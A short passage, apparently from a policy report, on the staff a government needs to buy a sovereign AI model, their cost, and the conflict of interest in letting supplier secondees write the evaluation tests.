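Britain's guidelines, which predate language models, suggest a team with specialists in data, engineering, security, delivery and commercial negotiation. A government buying a sovereign model also needs someone who can write and run private tests, an engineer who can load the weights and estimate running costs, and a lawyer who understands software licences and export controls. Eight such people would cost about $2 million a year at $250,000 each, or 2 per cent of a $100 million contract.

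Many of the people with these skills work for the suppliers. Digital Transformation Canada plans to bring in private-sector specialists for short assignments and have them teach permanent staff to evaluate and buy new technology. Britain runs similar secondments. The arrangement is cheap and brings in recent experience, but a specialist who expects to return to Cohere or Microsoft in a year should not write the tests used to choose between those companies. Permanent officials should choose the questions, set the pass marks and sign the contract, while visiting specialists can train the team and build its tools.
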